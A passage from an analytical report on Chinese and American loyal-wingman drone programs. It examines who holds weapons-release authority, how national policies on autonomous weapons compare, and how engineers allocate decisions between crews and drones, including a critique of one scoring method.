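The word 目标 can also be mistranslated, because it means both "objective" and "target". The terminology standard defines 目标排序 as ranking a mission's objectives by value, cost, risk and urgency, which helps to assign tasks, and gives "objective ranking" as the English term. The main standard uses the same expression for screening and ranking the objects that the system will act on, and software that does this is already helping to decide what to attack.

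Ma Jun of Global Times saw a version of this sequence at China Electronics Technology Group's stand at the 2024 Zhuhai airshow. A person selects the units and then the target, and the software organizes the attack by itself. Ma compared the process to a real-time strategy game. The company also showed a truck that carries 48 swarm drones. The order of decisions is the same for these drones, although they are not wingmen.

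### Law, ethics and China's position at the United Nations

In 2008, Litan, Xue and Song listed international legal obligations among the limits on how people and combat drones can work together. Three legal principles apply directly to weapons release. Distinction requires attackers to separate military targets from civilians, proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. A drone that chooses when to bomb has to apply these rules itself, which a drone that only scouts or keeps formation seldom has to do. Proportionality is especially hard to express as numbers in an order.

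Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It lists five basic characteristics of unacceptable systems, which the table applies to an armed wingman that a human crew can recall.

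| Characteristic | Meaning in China's 2022 paper | Does the recallable wingman have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough lethal payload, and the means to use it | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire execution of a task | No, if the crew can intervene during the task |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to end the operation once it has started | No, as long as a recall order can reach it |
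| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets | No, if it attacks only certain targets under certain conditions |
| Evolution | Learns by itself from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected | No, unless it keeps learning in this way |

China describes its list of five characteristics as open to additions, but it suggests banning only weapons that have all five. A wingman that can be recalled would therefore fall outside the ban, however freely it picks its targets.

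China considers a highly autonomous weapon acceptable if it always remains under human control. This means that people can use it in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way, that it can be "suspended by human beings at any time", and that it complies with distinction, proportionality and precaution. A recallable wingman could meet these criteria while its link works. The criteria explicitly require that people be able to suspend the weapon, but not that a person approve each shot, so a drone that fires unless the crew stops it might also pass.

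A wingman that goes on to attack while jammed fits neither category. Nobody can suspend it while the link is down, so it fails the "at any time" condition for acceptable weapons. But it doesn't meet all the conditions for the ban either, because it still discriminates between targets and can't learn beyond expectations. A drone that stopped its attack whenever it lost contact would fit the acceptable category better. That design would differ from one that continued its preset task, which the 2025 standard requires cut-off units to be able to do.

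The criterion on learning may also become harder to apply. The same standard calls for "continuous evolution", in which a system automatically improves its own rules using data from past missions. Zhang and colleagues place drones that teach themselves at the highest of their five levels of teaming. Neither source says that the results should surprise the operators, so the systems they describe may not be ones China would ban. China encourages more specific ways to assess autonomy and evolution.

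Like the PLA authors, China's diplomats distinguish autonomy in flying from autonomy in firing. In their paper, they argue that even a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern if its autonomy plays no part in the "killing chain", which runs from observation through decision to action. They also argue that autonomy in certain links of the chain doesn't necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate. This second claim would allow a drone to find and rank targets while a person decides whether to attack. They don't name any link that a human must control.

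Seven European countries proposed a similar division in the 2022 talks, with a lower threshold for a ban. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, they would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The European ban, unlike the Chinese one, would cover a drone that nobody could control or stop but that attacked only radars and never learned anything new.

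The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who consider China's threshold for a ban extremely high. The Chinese delegates they interviewed didn't accept that the definition was narrow. The delegates expected weapons with no human oversight to exist soon, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. They may be right, but the suggested ban would cover such a weapon only if it were also indiscriminate and capable of unexpected learning.

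China (2025) calls for military AI to put people first, comply with international humanitarian law and keep unintended casualties low. It supports further talks but doesn't restate the five characteristics. Under the 2022 paper, each country would choose its own specific measures for acceptable weapons, so China's regulations would determine whether a J-20S crew has to approve every shot.

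## What Chinese analysts conclude from American loyal-wingman programs

China hasn't published its rules on whether a J-20S crew must approve every shot, but Chinese analysts write openly about how American crews control drones. Most of the teaming projects in their surveys are American. Zhang and colleagues list 19 projects that began between 1993 and 2023, of which 16 were American, two were British and one was American and Australian.

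Much of the early American work gave crews more control over the drone. A 1996 program paired an Apache attack helicopter with a Hunter reconnaissance drone, and its later stages added live video and then direct control of the drone's payload and flight. Four more projects on the list date from 2003 and 2004. In one, a C-130 transport served as a flying control station for a Predator drone. In another, the crew of an F-15E fighter gave spoken orders to a T-33 jet trainer, which stood in for a drone and gathered information on targets. A third tested communications and flight with the X-45A combat drone, and the fourth tested new electronics for an Apache working with a Shadow drone. Zhang and colleagues describe these four projects briefly, mentioning orders, data and flying but not permission to fire.

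Chinese engineers kept citing this work for years. A 2003 conference review of the Apache electronics program still appeared in a Chinese reference list more than fifteen years later.

In 2017, Jia Gaowei and Hou Zhongxi published a study on the state of American manned-unmanned teaming. Both were at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology by 2024, when they co-wrote *Review of research on multi-UAV collaborative mission planning method* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), on dividing tasks and planning routes for groups of drones. Zhang Lu and colleagues wrote about American operations and key technologies for a tactical-missile journal in 2022, and Jiang Peng and colleagues covered foreign teaming more widely in 2023. The 2026 air-combat paper from the Air Force Engineering University and its partners cites the 2022 and 2023 papers, along with three reports from the Mitchell Institute,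 an American air-power research organization.

The American Loyal Wingman program began in 2015. Lv and colleagues associate it with the XQ-58A, a drone that first flew in March 2019 and by 2023 had become an electronic-warfare platform for the F-35 fighter. Zhang and colleagues instead list a converted F-16 as the program's drone. They say the program tested software for planning missions, telling friend from foe, ranking targets and managing the pilot's workload. These functions support the decision to shoot but don't determine who makes it.

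### How much the American drone decides, in Chinese accounts

In *协同作战无人机*, a 2025 PLA Daily article on drones that fight beside crewed aircraft, Zhang Pu and Chai Shuiping borrow the idea of levels from self-driving cars.

| Level | What the drone can do | American examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Functional | Processes data, takes off and lands by itself, but still can't do without people | MQ-9 |
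| 2. Mission | Navigates, tracks targets and can attack when satellite navigation is poor, with some dependence on an operator's instructions | V-BAT |
| 3. Cooperative | Flies partly on its own and makes simple decisions, with almost no need for a dedicated operator | XQ-58A, MQ-20, X-62A |
| 4. Guiding | Replans its tasks during the mission and suggests tactics to the crew | Early forms: XQ-67A, YFQ-42A, YFQ-44A |
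| 5. Wise | Completes the whole cycle from observation to action unattended | None |

The scale measures ability, so it does not reliably show who approves a shot. A level 2 drone can carry out some attacks autonomously. A level 4 drone is much more capable, but it offers the crew suggestions, which implies that the crew still chooses. The whole cycle runs without people only at level 5, which Zhang Pu and Chai say no country has reached.

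These analysts make bolder predictions about future drones, which they expect to decide quickly whether to fight at all and to cope as a person would if human control fails. To make this possible, they want engineers to preset the drones' decision rules and task priorities. They discuss American, Russian, Australian and other foreign drones but no Chinese ones, so this is a forecast about the technology and not a proposal for the J-20S.

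*美最新无人战斗机首飞* (2025), a Chongqing newspaper article about the first flight of a new American combat drone, is more skeptical. It argues for moving the control station into the air because it is unrealistic, in the short term, to expect a drone's software to make the best command decisions in a fast-changing battle. By this reasoning, pilots are needed because the drone makes poor decisions, and their role should shrink as the software improves.

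Yang and Zhang (2024), two researchers at a Chinese aviation-industry research center, conclude in *Analysis on the Development and Operation of Collaborative Combat Aircraft* that the US Air Force wants loyal-wingman drones to make crewed aircraft more effective. They expect the drones to scout together, strike surface targets and fight for control of the radio spectrum. A drone that only jams radars doesn't need weapons-release authority, so the mix of missions affects how often anyone needs it.

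Wang Haifeng's *Development of high performance collaborative combat UAVs* (2024) treats autonomy as one of several design choices. It reviews how the relationship between people and drones has changed, then discusses autonomy and coordination, distributed and concentrated designs, and performance and cost. These choices affect one another. A drone that relies on close coordination depends more on its data link, and the sensors and computers that would let it operate without the link add to its cost.

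The pilot's workload also depends on the number of drones. The Chongqing article describes an early plan by Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, for about 1,000 drones. Four hundred would fly with a new fighter and 600 with upgraded F-35s, two to each crewed aircraft. At that ratio, a pilot would face at most two requests to fire at once, compared with six in the earlier example.

Chinese authors say less about American weaknesses, and the ones they mention are mostly strategic or industrial. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write in *The United States Military's Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Collaborative Combat Projects* that American offensive weapons are in difficulty because opponents have become better at keeping US forces out of a region. They say the United States therefore hopes AI can manage complex tasks and coordinate aircraft precisely, and they expect future teams to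 be tougher, cheaper and quicker to assemble. Zhang Pu and Chai write that manufacturing, supply chains and support limit drones of this kind in every country, not only the United States.

### What the Americans have tested and what their policy requires

General Atomics and Anduril are building drones for the US Air Force's current loyal-wingman program, Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A both flew in 2025. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reports that a ground station controlled the YFQ-42A's first flight, while Anduril said its drone managed its own flight controls and throttle under an operator's watch. Anduril also advertises that the YFQ-44A's software can identify targets by itself. A crew could still decide whether to fire on them.

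Pilots of existing fighters will control these drones with a tablet, according to European Security & Defence (2025), while the future F-47 will have built-in controls. The F-22 will be the first fighter to control them. Asia Times describes a test in which an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, in a mock mission over Nevada. The Air Force plans to buy 100 to 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft in the first phase.

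In July 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Warner (2026) writes in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes that the drone "locked on and fired". That wording doesn't specify whether a person approved the shot or the drone took it under a preset rule, an ambiguity also found in many Chinese reports.

US policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department revised in January 2023, calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator might do this by choosing a single target. The directive also permits weapons that select and attack targets after a person activates them, though senior officials must review most of these before development and again before fielding. If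 a weapon can't keep an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must stop or get more input from an operator.

In the earlier example of the jammed drone and the trucks, this last rule would not necessarily stop the bomb, because the drone could still be within the time and area the crew had in mind when it approved the attack. China's 2022 paper emphasizes that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, whereas the American directive would give priority to the judgment people exercised beforehand. A crew that had approved the target and then lost contact could therefore defend the attack more easily under the American text than under the Chinese one.

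DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes a division of work in more detail on its page about Air Combat Evolution, a program that trained AI to dogfight. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) quotes the page. A human "may" plan the engagement, choose and rank the targets and pick the weapon, while the software handles the details of maneuvering and "engagement tactics". DARPA's wording makes the human's role optional. The timing of a shot could also count as a detail of tactics, in which case the software would decide when to fire at the target the crew had chosen.

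The Chinese descriptions hold up fairly well against these sources. Zhang Pu and Chai call the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A semi-autonomous, as does Moscioni, who places the program's goal between conditional and high automation. But they put both aircraft at the same level of autonomy and leave out that one made its first flight under ground control, while the other's own software managed its first flight. They also call the X-62A an intelligent drone, but it is a modified F-16 with a cockpit, and Moscioni correctly treats it as a crewed aircraft for testing AI.

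A newer study, *US Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) Development Analysis* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), overstates the program's progress. Its researchers, from China's air-to-air missile academy, a PLA unit and Northwestern Polytechnical University, describe CCA as entering intensive flight tests, being commissioned and forming combat capability. But the July missile shot was still a test, and the "Y" in YFQ-44A marks a prototype.

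### A design to learn from, a threat and a case for funding

Chinese analysts put the American programs to three different uses, and each gives them a reason to look at different things.

Engineers use the American example as a source of designs. Lv and colleagues write that Chinese architectures for crewed-unmanned teams mainly follow DoDAF, the US Defense Department's standard for describing complex systems, which Chinese engineers then adapt and extend. Its diagrams show who takes part, what each person or machine does and what information passes between them. DoDAF doesn't specify where human approval goes, so a designer can show it as a separate step or include it in "attack", as in the earlier DoDAF-based model of a fighter taking over a drone.

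Jia Gaowei's work shows how studying foreign programs can lead to specifications. *Analysis of Key Capabilities and Technologies for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (Zhan, Jia and colleagues, 2024), published seven years after his survey with Hou, compares projects from several countries and then sets targets for a future drone. The drone's radar cross-section, a measure of how large it looks to radar, should be 0.001 to 0.005 square meters from the front and 0.05 to 0.1 square meters from the side and rear. The drone should also withstand turns of 11 to 15 g and have an autonomy level above 5.

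All else being equal, the distance at which a radar detects a target grows with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section. On these figures, a radar that detects a one-square-meter target at 200 kilometers would detect this drone from the front at about 36 to 53 kilometers and from the side at about 95 to 112 kilometers. Circling near an air-defense site while waiting for permission to fire would therefore be more dangerous than flying straight in, which gives planners a reason to seek approval early.

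The other two targets concern control of the drone. Few pilots can withstand more than about 9 g, so at 15 g the drone could make turns that its crewed partner couldn't follow, and software would have to steer it through them. "Above level 5" is harder to interpret because autonomy scales differ. The US Air Force's research laboratory uses ten levels, according to Lv and colleagues, and a Chinese proposal from 2011 uses nine, but Zhang Pu and Chai's scale stops at level 5.

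For air-defense specialists, the American drones are a threat. Zhao and colleagues published their study in an air-defense journal that their Shanghai institute helps publish, in a section on drone cooperation and countermeasures. Two of the articles just before it cover radar detection of drones and ways to defeat swarms. *Research on Cooperative Operation of the U.S. Manned Fighter and UAV* (Liu and Wang, 2023), from the PLA Army's artillery and air-defense academy, examines American tactical exercises, including deep strikes by formations of fighters and bombers. Guo's colleagues at the missile academy may have two reasons for interest, since their institute could arm Chinese drones and design missiles to shoot down American ones.

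A defender has reason to care who holds weapons-release authority on the other side, because jamming stops only a drone that needs permission for each shot. The defender would need decoys or interceptors against a drone that can continue its attack alone.

Third, Chinese analysts use the American programs to argue for more research at home. Lv and colleagues say China "must" develop AI vigorously to gain the advantage in modern war. They consider Chinese research on cockpit interaction to be at an early stage, with shallow theory and little application, and Chinese work on teams facing an active opponent insufficient. *UAV swarms and their takeoff method for high-end warfare* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) makes a similar argument for swarms. It examines what several cheap American drones cost and what Chinese launch systems lack, then recommends a folding-wing drone of more than 150 kilograms for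 China.

China's national science foundation gave grants to Lv's team, and researchers who hope for state support have some reason to make the foreign lead look large. The team's criticisms may still be right, and CNA found similar doubts about Chinese autonomy in the country's technical journals. But this incentive makes a Chinese author's praise for an American drone's independence weak evidence of what the drone can do, especially when the praise comes from a manufacturer's advertising.

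### Is China copying?

Foreign commentators often describe Chinese loyal wingmen as copies of American ones. Dong Hualong, a colonel in Taiwan's air force, partly supports this view in *協同戰鬥飛行器的發展與運用*, where he writes that Chinese research on drones for the J-20 followed the development of the American program. But he also writes that the two powers chose such drones without any prior agreement, which suggests they may have reached the same conclusion independently.

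The evidence of borrowing is strongest for ideas and methods. Moscioni notes that a 2009 US Air Force plan already discussed "loyal wingman technology". The Chinese term, 忠诚僚机, is a literal translation of "loyal wingman". The US Department of Defense Architecture Framework (DoDAF) is another clear case. About 15 of the 48 works Wang cites are American government documents, including four Pentagon drone roadmaps. He cites far less Russian and European material.

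Zhang and colleagues' five levels of teaming rise from shared data to crew control of the drone's launch and recovery, partly following NATO's scale for drone control. The levels also incorporate a separate scale of machine ability, which ends in drones that teach themselves. The highest level therefore combines the most independent drone with the most extensive crew control. Such a team is possible, but the scheme doesn't specify whether the crew's or the drone's choice of target prevails when they differ.

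Chinese analysts also draw on German work. To illustrate how software could help a pilot manage several drones, Lv and colleagues use two designs by Axel Schulte and his colleagues at the German armed forces' university in Munich. In one, software on the crewed aircraft helps the pilot make decisions, and software on the drone carries out the tasks it receives.

The Chinese and American aircraft differ more than the literature does. The F-22's only pilot has to fly and work the tablet, whereas the J-20S has a second crew member who can manage the drones. China's GJ-11 was already in service when the American CCAs had just begun flying. The GJ-11 resembles the X-47B, a tailless drone that the US Navy tested on aircraft carriers, and Chinese designers may well have learned from it, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove copying because anyone designing a stealthy aircraft has good reason to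 remove the tail. The turns and radar signature that Zhan and colleagues specify also suggest a more demanding aircraft than the cheap, quickly developed series that Yang and Zhang see in the American program, although China may never build to those targets.

CNA calls the overall pattern "competitive convergence". China and the United States both now appear to be building their next fighters around a crew, although many people in both countries expected drones to replace fighter pilots quickly. Both face similar problems, including jammed links and software that handles unexpected situations poorly, so their solutions are likely to have something in common.

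China's military situation differs from America's, however. Zhao and colleagues see American teaming as a way to get through defenses that keep US forces at a distance. In a war over Taiwan, China would own many of those defenses and would fight close to its own bases. Its drones could make shorter flights with more ground stations within reach, so people in the rear could more easily keep some control. A Chinese team that attacked American ships or bases far out in the Pacific would lose that advantage and face much the same problem as the Americans.

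China would find release authority the hardest part of the American model to copy from open sources. Chinese engineers can read about the diagrams, the control levels and the tablet, but the Air Force hasn't published the steps a pilot must complete before a CCA fires. Directive 3000.09 makes the "appropriate" level of human judgment depend on the weapon and the circumstances.

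## Engineering methods for assigning decisions to person or machine before a mission

Engineers who build a command system have to decide, for each function, what the person does and what the software does. Chinese engineers call this decision allocation (决策分配). In 2014, Liu, Chen and Kong described an early method for formations of crewed and unmanned aircraft in *Decision allocation of C2 system based on ULMADM*. C2 means command and control, and ULMADM is a technique for combining expert opinions given as ranges of words, such as "between normal and large". All three researchers worked at an electro-optic control laboratory in Luoyang, and Liu's 2010 doctoral thesis was about crewed aircraft and combat drones attacking ground targets together. They also published the method in Chinese, as *Decision allocation method of intelligent command and control system based on ULMADM* (2014).

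Automation reduces a commander's workload, but Liu and colleagues warn that it can also weaken the commander's understanding of what is happening. They therefore look for a level of automation that suits each function, so that the person's intuition and experience can complement the machine's speed and accuracy.

### From a list of functions to a level of automation

Before the formation flies, analysts first break the command system down into a list of decision-making functions, using the mission's background, its objective and the available intelligence. For the strike on an enemy radar, the list might include grouping the contacts, ranking the threats, assigning each drone a job and approving the bombing.

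In the second step, analysts assign the functions that a single simple rule can settle without scoring. Some clearly suit a person or a machine, and policies or regulations restrict others.

Experts then rate how much each remaining function draws on eight human strengths, including learning from experience, recognizing patterns and creativity, and on eight machine strengths, such as fast calculation and working without a break. The two lists come from a 1987 US Defense Department human-engineering handbook and from Liu's thesis.

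The fourth step turns these scores into a range of automation levels, and the fifth picks one level from the range. Liu and colleagues use a ten-level scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the radar strike, an example that does not come from the paper.

| Level | What the system does | What this could mean for the radar strike |
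|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The crew finds the radar in the drone's pictures, aims and drops the bomb |
| 2 | Offers possible decisions or plans | The display lists all three emitters as possible targets |
| 3 | Narrows the choice | The display removes the weather station |
| 4 | Recommends one option | The display marks one emitter as the radar, and the crew drops the bomb |
| 5 | Carries out the plan if the operator agrees | The drone attacks once the crew says yes |
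| 6 | Carries out the plan unless the operator vetoes it in a limited time | The drone attacks in fifteen seconds unless the crew stops it |
| 7 | Acts automatically and notifies the operator | The drone attacks and reports it |
| 8 | Acts and informs the operator on request | The drone attacks and reports it if the crew asks |
| 9 | Acts and decides whether to inform the operator | The drone attacks and may not report it |
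| 10 | Decides everything and refuses intervention | The drone attacks and ignores an order to stop |

For release authority, the important boundary is between levels 5 and 6, where the crew's approval gives way to a veto.

### Grouping targets

Liu and colleagues demonstrate the method on target grouping, which means clustering detected objects that belong together. If a sensor shows eleven aircraft, grouping might sort them into a bomber with four escorts and a separate patrol of six.

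The experts rated how much each strength contributes to this function on a scale of eleven terms, from "minimum" (−5) to "maximum" (5), and could give a range instead of a single value. The strengths' weights came from the analytic hierarchy process, a standard way of turning judgments about relative importance into numbers. Learning from experience carried the most weight on the human side (0.287), and working without a break carried the most on the machine side (0.228). The paper gives the weighted totals as 1.138 to 2.224 for the human and 0.942 to 2.482 for the machine.

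The next figure, *p*, expresses how likely it is that the human total is at least as large as the machine total. If the human range runs from *a* to *b* and the machine range from *c* to *d*, then

*p* = 1 − (*d* − *a*) / ((*b* − *a*) + (*d* − *c*)),

with any result below 0 or above 1 set to that limit. Two identical ranges give 0.5. Although *p* looks like a probability, it measures only how two sets of expert opinions overlap, and nobody counted how often people or machines grouped targets correctly.

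Liu and colleagues report a *p* of 0.538, a slight advantage for the human. They convert it into a range for the automation level *A*, where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number:

floor(10(1 − *p*)) − 1 ≤ *A* ≤ floor(10(1 − *p*)) + 1.

With *p* at 0.538, 10(1 − *p*) is 4.62, which rounds down to 4. The range is therefore levels 3 to 5.

Three experts then rated each of the three levels against five criteria, again with ranges from −5 to 5. The operator's mental workload had a weight of 0.351, reliability 0.284, situation awareness 0.227, system cost 0.074 and decision risk 0.037. (The weights total 0.973 instead of 1, which doesn't affect the ranking.) When the method merges the three opinions on a level, the middle one counts for about half the result, which limits the influence of an unusually generous or harsh expert.

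Applying the same formula for *p* to the merged scores gives level 4 a value of 0.732 against level 3 and 0.723 against level 5. The method converts these values into a priority by adding them together with 0.5 for level 4's comparison with itself and a constant of 0.5, then dividing the total by six. Level 4's priority is 0.409, compared with 0.295 for level 3 and 0.296 for level 5. This is a clear lead, because the priorities of three options add up to 1 and none can exceed 0.5. At level 4, the software recommends one way of grouping the targets and the operator decides whether to use it.

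### An error that changes the range

The priority of 0.409 follows from the experts' scores, but the 0.538 doesn't follow from the printed totals. Those totals give

*p* = 1 − (2.482 − 1.138) / (1.086 + 1.540) = 0.488.

The cause is probably a lost minus sign. The experts appear to have rated the contribution of human creativity between −2 and 0. If the −2 is entered as +2, the lower end of the human total becomes 1.383, and the formula gives exactly 0.538. The printed 1.138 may be a misprint of 1.383. With the minus sign restored, the human total ranges from 0.611 to 2.224 and *p* falls to 0.407.

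Both 0.488 and 0.407 produce a range of levels 4 to 6. The experts never scored level 6, at which the operator has only a veto. It might have scored below level 4, but the first expert rated level 5 slightly above level 4 and might have preferred still more automation.

When *p* is above 0.5, the formula gives a range that never goes beyond level 5, so the system always needs the operator's agreement. At 0.5 or below, the range includes at least one level at which the system can act without agreement, and at 0.3 or below, it includes only such levels. Near 0.5, a small change in the experts' ratings can therefore determine whether designers consider replacing approval with a veto.

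The conversion from *p* to a level is also arbitrary. The ten levels are in order, but the steps between them aren't equal, and there is no evident reason why an even match between person and machine should lead to level 5. An even match, where *p* is about 0.5, can mean that both are excellent at a function or that both are terrible at it. Liu and colleagues include a chart that would distinguish these cases, with human effectiveness on one axis and machine effectiveness on the other, but the formula in their example doesn't use it.

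### Where weapon release would fit

Target grouping comes well before any decision to fire, and the paper never mentions weapon release. Judging from the method's structure, release would probably belong in the second step, because policies and regulations can settle a function there before any scoring begins. If the rules required a crew member to approve each shot, the designers would assign approval to the person, however much faster the machine was.

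Without such a rule, weapon release would go through the same scoring as target grouping. In the example, decision risk has so little weight that a one-point improvement in the operator's workload outweighs a nine-point worsening in risk. That may be acceptable for grouping, since an operator who notices a mistake can regroup the targets, but it is a poor fit for weapon release because nobody can reverse a mistaken strike. None of the five criteria covers the law or responsibility for the result. Even if designers added such criteria and changed the weights, a large enough saving in workload could still outweigh them, which a rule in the second step would prevent.

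The second step can assign a function to either the person or the machine. A navy that wanted its ships to shoot down incoming missiles within seconds, for example, might write a rule giving that task to the machine. The method shows where a policy on weapons release would enter the design, but the designers have to get the policy from somewhere else.

Even when a firm rule governs weapon release, analysts may still use scores to assign the earlier functions to a person or a machine. If the software groups an airliner with two bombers and a busy operator accepts the grouping, the crew may later approve an attack on all three. Analysts who score each function separately could miss this danger, because grouping carries little risk until someone fires at a group.

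### How much the scores can support

The method depends on expert opinion at nearly every stage. Experts judge the contribution of each strength, the importance of the strengths and criteria, and the merits of each level. In the example, the first expert's scores put level 5 narrowly ahead, while the third expert's put it last by a wide margin, mainly because that expert thought it would help much less with workload and reliability. Recording such uncertainty as ranges of words is reasonable, but three other experts might well have chosen another level.

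Zhang and colleagues, in a survey of ways to evaluate crewed-unmanned teams, class multi-attribute methods of this general type as experience-driven. They recommend these methods for weighting different measures, a smaller task than choosing how much a machine may decide. They also describe evaluation by expert experience as highly subjective.

Liu and colleagues report no trial with pilots, so their paper can't show whether operators group targets faster or more accurately at level 4 than at level 5. A simulator test could have compared the two levels and measured how often operators accepted a bad recommendation. If they accepted nearly every recommendation, levels 4 and 5 would be nearly the same in practice.

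The chosen level also stays the same once the mission starts. An operator would get level 4 whether the display showed one group of targets or nine. Liu and colleagues expect designers to revise the allocation between missions as commanders become better trained and the software improves. Later Chinese work also lets authority change in flight. In *Human/unmanned-aerial-vehicle team collaborative decision-making with limited intervention* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), for example, the drone normally decides and the crewed leader can intervene.

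### Later design studies

Ten years after the Luoyang method, engineers at a flight-control institute of AVIC, China's main state-owned aircraft maker, were still trying to make allocation less dependent on opinion. In *System Architecture and Evaluation Method of Human-machine Collaboration in Flight Control System*, Che, Chen and colleagues call analyses done before operation "more subjective" than methods that learn during operation, and say that each case must be examined afresh. But they say few researchers have explored learning methods for this purpose, because of the uncertainties involved.

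Che and colleagues instead divide a task by the kind of thinking it requires. The machine handles skills, which are practiced actions such as holding an aircraft steady. The person handles work that requires knowledge, which means understanding a situation and planning for it. Both handle rules, which link a recognized situation to a response. Che and colleagues apply this division to recovering an aircraft from a spin, where software combines its own commands with the pilot's using a weighting fixed in advance.

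They also measure the effect on the person, which the 2014 paper doesn't do. They interviewed five trained drone pilots to set the weights in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. When pilot and software shared control, workload scores fell and more of the aircraft recovered from spins. Five people is a small group, and spin recovery has a clear right answer that a decision to attack may lack, but the study still offers evidence that expert ratings can't provide.

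Authority to release weapons would be hard to assign under this scheme. "Attack any hostile radar inside the marked area" is a rule, so either the person or the machine could apply it. But working out why three trucks have just parked beside the radar requires knowledge, which the scheme assigns to the person. The same decision to fire could therefore depend on a rule or on knowledge, depending on what the drone finds, and the designers don't know that in advance.

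Che and colleagues report that, as AI improves, pilots want more direct control over their own aircraft but care less about how a drone flies than about whether it supports their mission. This finding fits a team in which the drone steers itself and the crew keeps authority over tasks, but it doesn't show whether pilots would let a drone choose what to bomb.

The 2014 scores also don't account for trust. Che and colleagues describe a game-theory model in which a machine either intervenes or holds back, and the crew either trusts its decisions or doesn't. The stable combination depends on how likely people are to make mistakes and how quickly their workload changes. A division of decisions that looks efficient could fail if the crew distrusts the software and checks everything it does.

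Other researchers design the whole team at once. *Design method of organizational structure for MAVs and UAVs heterogeneous team* describes how to choose a team's structure while allowing for adjustable autonomy. It evaluates the team's physical and "intelligent" resources, the efficiency and vulnerability of its network, and how reliably it carries out tasks, with communication delay as a constraint. Liu and colleagues' five criteria don't include the network. An approval step that works well for one drone on a good link could be useless for a drone whose requests arrive late, so designers have good reason to consider approval steps and the network together.

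Related work models the architecture of a team. Cao Yunfeng, of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, co-wrote a 2020 model that used the American DoDAF standard. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) returned to the design of team operations in *Forward modeling methodology for system of systems architecture*.

In *Design and Verification of Manned-unmanned Collaborative Combat Capability System Based on MBSE*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional model-based design doesn't fully show complex combat logic and neglects the circumstances in which parts of a system exchange data. They connect a design tool to a battlefield simulator so that engineers can test the logic, data exchanges and main algorithms together, early and cheaply. Such a test could reveal, for example, that a drone waits indefinitely for permission to release a weapon because the crew sent its approval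 over a jammed link. It would reveal less about how a tired operator judges a blurry picture, unless real operators took part.

The Chinese Institute of Command and Control's 2025 standard specifies a similar progression, from digital simulation to tests that include real hardware and then to trials with real vehicles. It also requires a terminal through which operators can monitor the system, give orders and intervene, but it contains no method for choosing which decisions those operators should make. Its performance measures cover the speed and quality of the machines' planning but not the operator's workload or understanding, so a system could do well on every measure while its operator had little idea what it was doing.

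*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a Chinese review from 2025, sorts decisions into human-led, machine-led and collaborative, according to the task and how people and machines interact. It concludes that the field "remains in its infancy" and lacks a unified, mature theory, so Chinese engineers probably don't all follow the 2014 method or any single successor to it. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists a 2016 paper by Zhong Yun, Yao Peiyang and Sun Yu on allocating decisions between a crewed aircraft and combat drones. By 2018, Zhong, Yao and others had moved on to how the crew should intervene during a mission.

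## Engineering methods for shifting control between pilot and drones in flight

The way the crew and drones divide decisions on the flight to a target may not suit the attack. In the strike on an enemy radar, the rear-seat operator of the J-20S might have little to do for twenty minutes and could easily adjust the drones' formation by hand. Then, within a minute, a missile warning sounds, one drone reports an engine fault and jamming slows the data link. The operator no longer has time to position each drone, and steering commands may arrive too late to be useful. The operator may want control back once the danger has passed.

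Engineers therefore want to shift authority between the pilot and the drones during a mission as the crew's workload, the threat and the quality of the link change. A heavy workload and a poor link are both reasons to give the drones more control. A greater threat usually adds to the workload, but it can also make mistakes more serious, which is a reason to leave some decisions with a person.

The system also needs a way to detect when the crew is busy. It could count unanswered requests or use eye trackers and pulse sensors, although Che and colleagues warn that wearing such devices can distort test results. Changing the controls may also reduce the need for a transfer. In *有/无人机协同操作界面的最佳交互方式评估*, Zhang Xinyue, Wu Xiaoli and colleagues (2025) had participants switch, move and close windows on a display for controlling crewed and unmanned aircraft together. Touch gestures and voice commands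 did significantly better than keys on task performance, eye-tracking measures and the participants' own ratings. Some of a pilot's overload may therefore come from awkward controls rather than too many decisions.

### Trading control and sharing it

Che and colleagues distinguish traded control from shared control. In traded control, either the person or the machine has full control, and one hands it to the other under certain conditions. In shared control, both contribute at the same time.

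The pilot and the software can share control of a drone's steering. If the pilot commands a heading of 40 degrees and the software calculates 60, a system that weights the two equally will fly the drone on a heading of 50. As the pilot gets busier, the system can gradually give the software more weight, so there is no single moment of handover.

A method that smoothly shifts control of steering between pilot and drone won't work for weapon release without major changes, because release is a yes-or-no decision and the two inputs can't be averaged. Designers can give the decision to the person or the machine, or require both to agree.

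### Huo and Duan's authority-transfer game

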